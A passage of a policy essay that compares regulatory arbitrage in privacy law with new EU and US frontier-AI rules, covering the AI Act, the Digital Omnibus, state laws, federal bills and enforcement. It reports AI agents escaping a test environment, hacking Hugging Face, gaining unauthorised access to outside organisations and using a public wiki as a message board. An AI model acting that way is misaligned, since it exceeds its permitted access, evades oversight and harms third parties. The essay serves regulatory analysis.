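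Those deadlines would have greatly affected the Facebook advertising case. But the regulation came into force on 1 January 2026 and covers only cases from 2 April 2027 onwards, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*. It is too early to know whether authorities will meet the deadlines, and they could use early closure to clear a backlog without examining conduct that a company has since stopped.

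The regulation also keeps the existing rule for assigning a lead authority. A company will still be able to choose its lead regulator by choosing where to run its European business, although it should gain less from choosing a slow one. For general-purpose AI models, by contrast, the EU gave enforcement to the European Commission.

### Moving 1.5 billion users to another contract

Until 2018, Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary. The GDPR applies to a company established in the EU wherever its users live, so a user in India or Brazil would have gained rights under it. In April 2018, a month before the law took effect, Reuters reported that Facebook was moving its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to terms with its American parent. The change affected about 1.5 billion people, roughly 80% of those under the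 Irish terms.

Facebook replied that it offered the same privacy controls to everyone, and that it was changing the contract because EU law requires specific wording that other countries' laws do not. That may have been accurate, and a user in Mumbai would have seen little difference on the day of the change. But she now depended on Facebook's promise for protections she could otherwise have claimed as a right, including by complaining to the Irish authority.

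The move reduced the number of people who could bring a complaint or a claim under the GDPR. Facebook's maximum fine stayed at about $1.6 billion, four percent of its 2017 revenue, because the maximum depends on worldwide turnover regardless of which users a case concerns.

Facebook's move is the clearest case of arbitrage in this section. The product, the users and the data stayed the same, the company had a choice, and the timing makes it very likely that the new law influenced its decision. LinkedIn also moved its non-European users to an American contract the following month. Many websites achieve something similar without changing their contracts, by giving the GDPR's protections only to visitors from the EU.

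Moving users to another country's terms only works where their own country has a weaker law. After Britain left the EU, Google and Facebook also moved British users to American terms. But Britain's version of the GDPR covers any company that offers services to people there, so its main duties still applied. Brazil's comprehensive privacy law took effect in 2020, and India passed one in 2023. As more countries pass laws that protect their users wherever the company is based, the choice of contract should matter less.

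### Who polices broadband privacy

Internet providers can see much of what their customers do online. In the United States, whether the FTC or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) protects those customers depends on whether internet access is classified as a common carrier service. The FTC Act excludes common carriers, such as telephone companies, and the FCC regulates them instead. The classification of internet access has changed several times.

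The FCC classified broadband as a common carrier service in 2015, mainly so it could require providers to treat all internet traffic alike. This removed broadband from the FTC's jurisdiction. In October 2016 the FCC adopted privacy rules that required opt-in consent before a provider used or shared sensitive information such as browsing history, app use and precise location. Providers complained that Google and Facebook could collect much the same information under the FTC's looser approach. This was a valid objection, and Schwartz had made the same point about telephone companies and Google in 2009.

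Congress repealed the stricter rules rather than removing the difference by extending them to everyone. The repeal passed by 50 votes to 48 in the Senate and 215 to 205 in the House, and President Trump signed it on 3 April 2017. The procedure Congress used also forbids an agency to adopt substantially the same rule again without a new law. Most of the rules had not yet taken effect, so providers did not have to change their conduct, and nobody can compare customers' privacy before and after.

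The repeal left the FCC with authority over broadband privacy but no detailed rules for more than a year. The FTC regained its authority in June 2018, after the FCC reversed its classification of broadband. The FCC tried to reclassify broadband again in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck down the attempt in January 2025. The FTC now polices broadband privacy under its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Maine law has also required providers to get customers' opt-in consent since 2020.

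The providers lobbied for a different regulator rather than rearranging their businesses, which makes this a borderline case of arbitrage. A related case fits better. In 2014 the FTC sued AT&T for slowing the connections of customers who had paid for unlimited mobile data. AT&T replied that its telephone service made it a common carrier, and that it was therefore exempt from FTC authority in everything it did, including mobile data, which was not then a common carrier service. Three appeal judges agreed in 2016. Had their ruling stood, a large technology company might have escaped the FTC altogether by buying a small telephone company. The full court reversed it in 2018, holding that the exemption covers only common carrier activities, and AT&T later settled for $60 million.

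That ruling defines the exemption by activity, as Nissenbaum and colleagues recommend for sectoral privacy laws in general.

FTC staff examined six large internet providers in 2021. They found that several combined browsing, location and other data for advertising, and that some sorted customers into groups by characteristics such as race and sexual orientation. The 2016 rules would have required consent for some of these practices. But the staff had no comparison group, and the repeal may only have allowed existing practices to continue.

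### Different borders

American companies gain most from choosing which legal category they fall under, such as hospital contractor or consumer app, or telephone service or information service. In the EU those categories matter much less, and companies gain more from choosing which national authority oversees them. Facebook's transfer relied instead on the difference between being inside and outside the EU. If a comprehensive American law left enforcement to each company's home state, it would recreate Ireland's problem in Delaware or Texas.

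These cases can't show how often companies choose their regime for its leniency. They came to light because users received new terms, regulators published their decisions or a lawsuit forced a company to explain itself. A start-up that quietly designs its product to stay outside HIPAA, or a company that considers moving and decides against it, leaves no such record. An estimate would need a list of companies that could have moved, including those that stayed, and a way to separate the effect of privacy law from that of tax, staffing and other reasons for being in Dublin.

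## The first years of AI law in the EU and the United States

AI law is too new for anyone to make such an estimate. The EU's enforcement powers over the most capable models are four months old, and California's law on frontier developers has been in force for less than a year. But the laws themselves are evidence, because the legislatures that wrote them could draw on decades of experience with sectoral and comprehensive privacy law. The EU passed one AI law for the whole economy and has since returned part of it to sector rules. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, but three American states have written rules for the developers of the most capable models, whatever industry uses them.

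### The AI Act's two layers

The EU adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024. Part of it regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as scraping photographs from the internet to build a face recognition database. Other uses are legal but "high-risk", including software that screens job applicants, scores people for credit or marks exams. The developer of such a system must assess its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records, let a person oversee it, and show that it meets the rules before selling it. AI used for safety in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, can also be high-risk.

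The other part applies to general-purpose models before anyone has chosen a use for them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains the case for treating them separately. Training fixes what a model can do, and every product built on it inherits those abilities. Because one model serves so many purposes, nobody can see all its risks by examining a single product.

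Developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, publish a summary of the training material and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, must also test the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. California's threshold is ten times higher, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would be presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside California's law.

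Suppose a small Spanish company builds a recruitment tool on an American model. The Spanish company must meet the duties for high-risk uses, and the American developer must meet those for models. An employment law alone would cover the tool but probably not the model underneath it, while a law on models alone would do little about how the tool ranks women who have taken maternity leave.

The AI Act is a horizontal law, but its list of high-risk uses shares a weakness with sectoral privacy statutes. The high-risk duties don't apply to a harmful use until somebody adds it to the list. The Commission can add some uses without a new law, which should be quicker than waiting for Congress to pass another statute like the VPPA.

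### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU postponed the high-risk duties before they began. The European Parliament passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates.

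| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans on sexual images of real people without consent and of children from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
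| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. A duty to make a system suitably accurate means little to an engineer until someone specifies how to measure accuracy. Schwartz and Ohm expected this problem from general wording. The EU postponed these duties, whereas it had let the GDPR take effect on schedule.

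The delay also creates a coverage gap based on launch date. Suppose one company launches a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027 and a rival launches an identical tool in January 2028. The rival must meet all the high-risk duties, while the earlier tool is exempt unless its maker substantially modifies it after the deadline. Tools for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Rushing a launch to avoid these duties would be regulatory arbitrage, but the deadline is still a year away, so nobody could have measured it yet.

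EU lawmakers returned machinery to its own sectoral law. Previously, the maker of a factory robot with an AI vision system would have had to satisfy both the EU's Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules. Now the Machinery Regulation sets the requirements, and lawmakers promised an equivalent level of health and safety. The Commission can also limit the AI Act's duties in other product sectors whose laws already contain equivalent AI requirements.

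This modestly supports the earlier prediction that adding a general law closes gaps but does little about overlap. Firms that already have a specialised regulator have a good reason to ask for an exemption once a horizontal law covers their industry. But the EU moved only one group of products, factory machines, which have had safety inspectors for generations. The change is therefore little evidence of a retreat from horizontal law in fields such as recruitment, which have no comparable product regulator.

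The Omnibus also narrowed the Act in smaller ways. An AI feature that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover of up to €150 million can now use simpler paperwork and face lower caps on fines. This relief is consistent with the evidence that the GDPR burdened small firms most.

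### A single supervisor, with exceptions

The Commission's AI Office enforces the duties on general-purpose models across the EU, so a developer cannot choose its supervisor by where it puts its European head office, as it can under the GDPR's one-stop-shop. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems that a developer builds on its own model and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

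So the AI Office would normally supervise a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model, while a national authority would supervise the Spanish recruitment tool. The rule also covers products from other companies in the same corporate group, so a developer can't come under a national authority just by moving its chatbot into a sister company. National authorities keep responsibility in certain cases where a sector already has specific supervision, so a single company may still answer to several regulators.

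The AI Act's preamble justifies the Commission's enforcement role by the expertise available at EU level, and the Parliament's summary of the Omnibus presents the wider role as a way to streamline the rules. Neither gives Ireland's record with Meta as a reason for centralising enforcement. Legislators may well have had the GDPR in mind, but the fact that centralised enforcement fits a problem with the GDPR does not establish that they did.

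Central enforcement also means that no other authority can easily step in on models if the AI Office is slow or short of staff. In privacy enforcement, the German and French data protection authorities could at least outvote the Irish one. The Parliament's summary commits the Commission to giving the office adequate staff, money and equipment. That commitment matters as much as the office's legal powers, because caseloads at HHS and European privacy authorities quickly outgrew their staff.

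### Four months of enforcement

The Commission could begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026) sets out its powers in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. It can demand documents, test a model or have others test it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Before such an order, it usually holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Fines for breaching the main duties, giving misleading answers or refusing access can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

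According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers of general-purpose AI models, found the requests less simple than their title suggested. The office asked extra questions about models with systemic risk. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn about violations that outsiders cannot see.

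More than 30 developers received requests, some about safety and security and others about copyright and transparency. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the office. That is a reasonable way to find out who is ignoring the law, but it means the number of requests is a poor measure of pressure on the largest developers.

A series of incidents put pressure on those developers. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The company filed an incident report with the Commission. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay", but a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when this one had arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether the company met the requirement. On 11 September Regnier said that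 the Commission could even recall models.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, disclosed in October that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about two incidents that summer, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the office was assessing their replies and that formal investigations could open that month.

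*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which gives a company an obvious defence if the model was still under test. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's systems is certainly in the real world. But the provision on real-world testing seems to be meant for planned trials, not escapes.

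If the defence succeeds, the EU will have a new kind of coverage gap, one that depends on the stage of a model's life rather than the developer's industry. The gap would matter in practice, since the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or systems across ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Another gap closes in August 2027, when models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply.

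Privacy law gives some idea of how long to wait before judging enforcement. France's fine on Google came almost eight months after the GDPR took effect, and the main case over Facebook's advertising took more than four years. An absence of fines after four months is therefore weak evidence of how the AI rules will be enforced. The Commission has shown that it is willing to question the largest American developers, but the record does not show whether it will impose a costly penalty on one of them. Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers that kind of enforcement politically fragile.

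### Three states write rules for developers

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take much the same approach. The comparison below draws mostly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

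| State law | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Outside audits | Maximum penalty per violation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Not required | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Not required | $3 million for repeat violations | Signed December 2025, effective January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Required for large developers | $3 million for repeat violations | Passed by the legislature in 2026 |

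(Illinois's bill still needed the governor's signature in June. By July, the sponsors of a federal bill were listing it among the state statutes they wanted to displace.)

All three require a large developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. The plan must explain what level of risk the developer would consider too high, how it protects the model from theft, and how it decides whether to use a model internally or release it. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. These are mainly disclosure duties. A developer that follows a weak plan would face less legal risk than one that breaks a strict plan, much as GoodRx got into trouble for breaking its own promises.

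The plans required by the state laws must cover internal use, which the EU's exclusion for testing may leave out. But the state laws are narrower in another respect. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In a comparison with the AI Act summarised by Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues found that SB 53 has no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, and no duty to report near misses. An agent that did $10 million of damage to each of 200 companies in separate incidents could cause $2 billion of harm without meeting the definition.

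HIPAA, the FCRA and other sectoral laws still apply when a hospital or a lender uses AI, so the states have in effect added a narrow horizontal layer on top of them. The state laws differ little so far. Three share a threshold and most of their definitions, and a compliance department would mainly notice the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A developer could comply with all three by hiring an auditor and reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 when lives are in imminent danger.

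### An order against the states and an accord with the companies

President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the FTC and the FCC to look for ways to override state rules, and officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

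An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Preemption has to come from the Constitution, from Congress or from an agency using power that Congress gave it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in the month the order was issued, and Illinois's legislature passed its bill the following year. The order failed to stop the two states it most directly affected. It may have discouraged other states from introducing bills, but legislative records wouldn't show that.

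In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a narrower restriction. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children but could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

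The administration has also asked developers for voluntary cooperation. In a June 2026 executive order, it requested about a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, with provisions on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (The Free Press Journal) calls it "morally binding" and mentions possible legislation later.

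The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. That day the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the summer's incidents. Each company will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date.

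Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor, but hiring one does not ensure that the audit will change how the company trains or releases a model. The accord also binds only the six companies that signed it, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon.

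Privacy law offers a discouraging precedent. A year after the trade association guidelines for wearables came out, HHS could not find a single company following them. The accord has a better chance because it involves six named companies, a president is watching them, and a missed deadline would be public. It might also have some legal force, because the FTC could try to treat a broken safety pledge as deceptive, as it has treated broken privacy promises. But that would require an administration that negotiated the pledge to be willing to sue over it.

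### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Neither has become law. Details of the July bill come from a summary by Rep. Trahan's office.

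| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $50 million | Model above 10^26 operations |
| Higher tiers | "Large" developers, defined much as in the state laws | "Large": revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in 36 months. "Very large": $5 billion and $10 billion |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifier for large developers, every six months | Annual audit for large developers; continuous assessment by a licensed verifier for very large ones |
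| Main penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to halt a model | None in the frontier provisions | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary, with penalties of $10 million per violation per day |
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate AI model development, for three years | New state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |

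The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, closes one gap in the June draft's coverage. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a frontier model and stay outside the June draft because its revenue was below $50 million. The July bill would require such a company to publish a report on the model and disclose critical incidents. The higher tiers still depend partly on revenue, so a company that had spent $3 billion on AI development but earned $20 million would remain in the lowest tier.

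The drafters also anticipated some regulatory arbitrage. The FRONTIER Act counts spending by affiliated companies, so a developer could not drop a tier by splitting itself up. It also counts the computing power used in later substantial modifications, so a developer would gain no advantage by stopping a training run just below the threshold and continuing it under another name. HIPAA has no comparable provision for a company that avoids its rules by signing up customers directly instead of through a hospital.

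Penalties are hard to compare because the laws calculate them differently. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue fails to publish a required report for 100 days. If California treated this as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. Either federal text would allow $100 million. The EU could fine a comparable breach of its duties up to 3% of turnover, or $600 million, regardless of its length. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the June draft might be less strict than the state laws, because it appears to cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day, while the states might count several violations in one day. That is possible for a short breach with many parts, but the federal penalty would probably be larger for a long one.

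The emergency power is the bigger change. It would let Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made fresh findings, and the developer could challenge either. Federal officials would have no other way to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. In June the United States had restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Cornelißen cites as a warning of how suddenly a model can become unavailable. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argued after the Fable restriction that such decisions need a transparent and legally sound procedure. It opposed the June draft as written, and wanted less preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

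The preemption clauses differ in scope. The June draft would displace any state law specifically about developing AI models but leave laws about their use in place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this would have removed a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The distinction between development and use is hard to apply. A law requiring age checks for chatbots governs use, but a law requiring a company to retrain its chatbot's model to refuse certain requests governs both use and development.

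The FRONTIER Act lists subjects instead. The training data law appears to survive, because it is not about catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets, though it also describes the clause as barring "new" state obligations, which could suggest that existing laws stay in force. It gives no end date for the clause, unlike the June draft, which set a three-year limit.

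The FCRA also limits state law by listing subjects, and disputes like the one over medical debt seem likely under this bill. For example, it is unclear whether a state law requiring developers to report smaller incidents would count as "incident reporting" on catastrophic risk. The bill still gives states a role in enforcement, similar to their role under COPPA, because their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for penalties.

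### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The EU and the United States are unusual in having rules aimed at the developers of general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues define "middle powers" as jurisdictions with economic or regulatory influence but no frontier developer of their own. They examined twenty, including the EU, and recorded individual provisions as of 30 July 2026 in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents.

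Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the sample have provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all provisions are in binding law. About three quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires companies to evaluate the models they develop.

Most countries have assigned AI regulation to existing regulators. Four in five of the bodies involved received their mandates before general-purpose AI was a regulatory category. Incident reports may therefore go through channels built for other purposes, and the duty to report usually falls on a bank, a platform or another company that uses AI. Prohibitions cover uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as their capabilities, so enforcement tends to come after harm has happened.

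This resembles the American approach to privacy more than the European one, although the reason may be practical. A country with no frontier developer can inspect a bank in its capital far more easily than a laboratory in San Francisco. The count of provisions also doesn't measure how well they work. A single binding rule with an active regulator might protect people better than ten strategy documents. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies can act on what they discover.

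Such countries might still benefit from European rules through the Brussels effect, and Schwab and colleagues present arguments for and against this. One view is that developers can easily limit compliance to the European market by selling the same model everywhere but giving the full safety documents only to European customers. That would be another Brussels shield, like the one for website tracking. The other view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that maintaining a separate, less safe version for other countries would cost too much.

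The answer probably depends on the duty. A developer can publish a training data summary for one audience and withhold it from another at almost no cost, at least until someone copies it. But if the developer trains a model to be less likely to help with a cyberattack, that change is part of every copy sold, unless the developer pays to make a second version.

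## Does the lesson carry over to frontier AI?

A safety measure that a developer trains into a model reaches every product built on it, and so does a defect. This makes it tempting to apply the lesson of privacy law directly to AI. Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Sectoral privacy laws left gaps because they bound particular types of holder, while the data moved on to others.
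2. General-purpose models move across uses in the same way.
3. Some frontier risks, such as the theft of a model or dangerous behaviour while its developer is using it internally, arise before any sector is involved.
4. Horizontal duties protect people only where somebody enforces them.
5. Developers therefore need horizontal duties with a capable enforcer, while sector regulators keep responsibility for uses.

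The privacy record is directly relevant to the claims about gaps and enforcement. The claim that models move the way data does is an analogy. Privacy law provides almost no evidence about risks inside a laboratory.

### Was the sectoral design to blame?

The patient in Ohio lost HIPAA's protection when her diagnosis reached an app. An opponent of horizontal rules can accept this and blame Congress instead of the sector-by-sector design. Congress could have extended HIPAA to health apps at any time in the ten years since HHS described the gap, and Washington State closed much of it with a law that covers only health data. On this view, AI needs only better medical, banking and employment laws.

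I think this objection is half right, or at least the record supports half of it.

Sectoral rules depend on a legislature that keeps noticing new problems, and Congress has failed to do this for so long that bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But Washington's law shows that a narrow law can cover data as it moves between organisations if its duties don't depend on the type of organisation. This supports attaching rules to whatever carries the risk, a more modest claim than saying broad laws work better than narrow ones. California's broad law barely changed the tracking of visitors who don't opt out, so covering every AI developer would also achieve little if the duties were light.

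### Do models move as data do?

A hospital, a bank and a law firm can all build on the same model, and each sector's regulator will see only how its own sector uses it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law regulated only how AI is used, the police would have to pursue each fraud, while the developer might have little duty to prevent the next 10,000.

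However, a hospital loses control of the copy when it sends a medical record to an app, while a developer that runs a model on its own computers keeps control of the model. The developer can watch how customers use it and can correct or withdraw it for everyone at once, whereas no single company could have recalled the Ohio patient's diagnosis from all six holders. This difference weakens the analogy with medical records, but it strengthens the case for duties on developers.

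Open-weight models are much more like data. Their developers publish the model's numerical parameters, or weights, so anyone can run a copy. The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that these models are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. Ball adds that people who have the weights can often remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power. The developer's duties do not pass to whoever downloads the model, just as a hospital's privacy duties do not pass to an app that receives a patient's records.

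Rules for developers can still require tests before the weights are released, when somebody can act on the results. But the committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, so those companies are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Horizontal duties for open-weight models would therefore work best before release, and only in countries with jurisdiction over the developer.

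### Risks that arise inside the developer

Health and banking regulators have little reason to inspect a frontier developer's security, because the theft of a model does not immediately harm a patient or a borrower. The same was true of the OpenAI agent's escape from its testing environment this summer. The Commons committee lists weak controls on internal use, training and containment among ten gaps in British law.

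General law covers some of this. Hacking and stealing trade secrets are crimes, and developers have strong commercial reasons to protect models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build. But those reasons reflect only the developer's own losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion through the attacks that followed. Better security that cut the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point would be worth $20 million to the developer and $220 million to society. A developer that cared only about its own money would not pay $50 million for it.

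Criminal law also fits badly when an AI agent does something that nobody intended. Governments may then improvise. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime with no due process for the company. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, the administration now regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. American developers therefore already face federal intervention across sectors, but without a statute designed for it.

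This premise is probably the strongest of the four, although it relies least on privacy law. The nearest privacy equivalent is the duty to notify people of data breaches. Researchers could measure its effect on identity theft because breaches are common. Thefts of frontier models will hopefully be much rarer, which would leave researchers with far fewer cases to study.

### A few firms with a lot to hide

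Enforcement may be much easier for frontier AI than for privacy. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten frontier firms in the United States, while millions of organisations hold personal data. If an agency with CalPrivacy's 54 posts supervised ten companies, it would have about five people for each. Zhou (2025) also expects the EU's central AI Office to avoid some of the inconsistency that arose because the GDPR relied on national authorities.

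Having only a few firms to oversee reduces regulators' workload but does not show them what the firms are doing. Anyone with the right software can count the trackers on a website, but outsiders can see how a developer uses an unreleased model only if the developer or the law gives them access. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, thinks that regulating AI's domestic applications is broadly feasible, but that frontier development poses a verification problem that makes enforcement different from that of earlier technologies with military uses.

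The small number of firms also makes regulatory capture more likely. Frontier AI meets most of Lancieri's conditions for capture, since a few companies share many interests and outsiders struggle to follow the technical detail. In newer work, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which a government sets a rule, companies comply or evade, and the government then tolerates the evasion or increases enforcement. They write that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of the GDPR. That claim is too strong, because Ireland has issued well over half of all GDPR fines by value. But other authorities had to pressure it in several of the largest cases, and an AI regulator with only ten firms to watch may have no other authorities able to do the same.

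The AI Office has a different weakness. It is part of the European Commission and is not legally independent, as Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*. But the GDPR requires its authorities to be independent. A developer's home government could press the Commission in trade negotiations to enforce the rules less strictly.

Even perfect enforcement would achieve little if the duties were easy to satisfy. Bullock reports that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices in little detail, and that the state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. Under the test used for privacy law, this is not an enforcement gap, because xAI does what the law requires.

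ARI complains that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This fairly describes the American state laws, which mostly require disclosure, but it is too sweeping for the EU, where developers of models with systemic risk must reduce the risks they find. ARI also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

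### Fines and catastrophes

Privacy regulators usually punish a violation after it has happened. This approach is tolerable when harms are small and frequent, because an authority can learn from early cases and raise the penalty for later ones, but it is poorly suited to a single catastrophe.

Suppose a precaution costs $50 million a year and removes a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The precaution is worth $100 million a year to society, so the developer should take it. But a company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, however large the damages, so avoiding the loss is worth only $20 million a year to it. A fine of 3% of a $20 billion turnover would add just $600,000 a year to the expected cost of skipping the precaution. Neither the damages nor the fine would persuade a company that considered only its expected profits to take the precaution.

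Fines become more useful if they punish the developer for omitting the precaution. If the regulator had a 20% chance of noticing the omission each year and could fine the developer $600 million for it, the expected fine would be $120 million, and the developer would pay for the precaution. But the regulator has to know which precautions work, and Ball thinks some technical questions in frontier AI currently have no good answers.

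Inspections, reports of near misses and a power to halt a model therefore matter more for frontier AI than for privacy. The privacy record contains little evidence about halting a product. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over four possible violations of the GDPR. It let the service resume on 28 April, after OpenAI made changes. According to *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, 2024), those changes did not seem to address all of the authority's concerns. The block led to changes within a month, far faster than any of the large fines did, but blocking a popular product also puts a regulator under pressure to settle for less than it asked for.

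### Rules that aim at the wrong target

On this argument, legislators should write general duties for a technology that is still changing quickly. Wolff and colleagues show how far wrong a first attempt can go. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required little more than transparency from chatbots. In early 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, still didn't expect the Act to cover generative AI in any depth. By that December, a year after ChatGPT's release, negotiators had agreed on extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, although France, Germany and Italy had objected that the law was supposed to regulate uses.

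Wolff and colleagues take this as a sign of how unsettled regulators' ideas about risk were. Legislators did correct the mistake in about a year, which Congress has not managed with health apps. But the EU was lucky with the timing, because if the Act had passed in 2022, legislators would have had to reopen a finished law.

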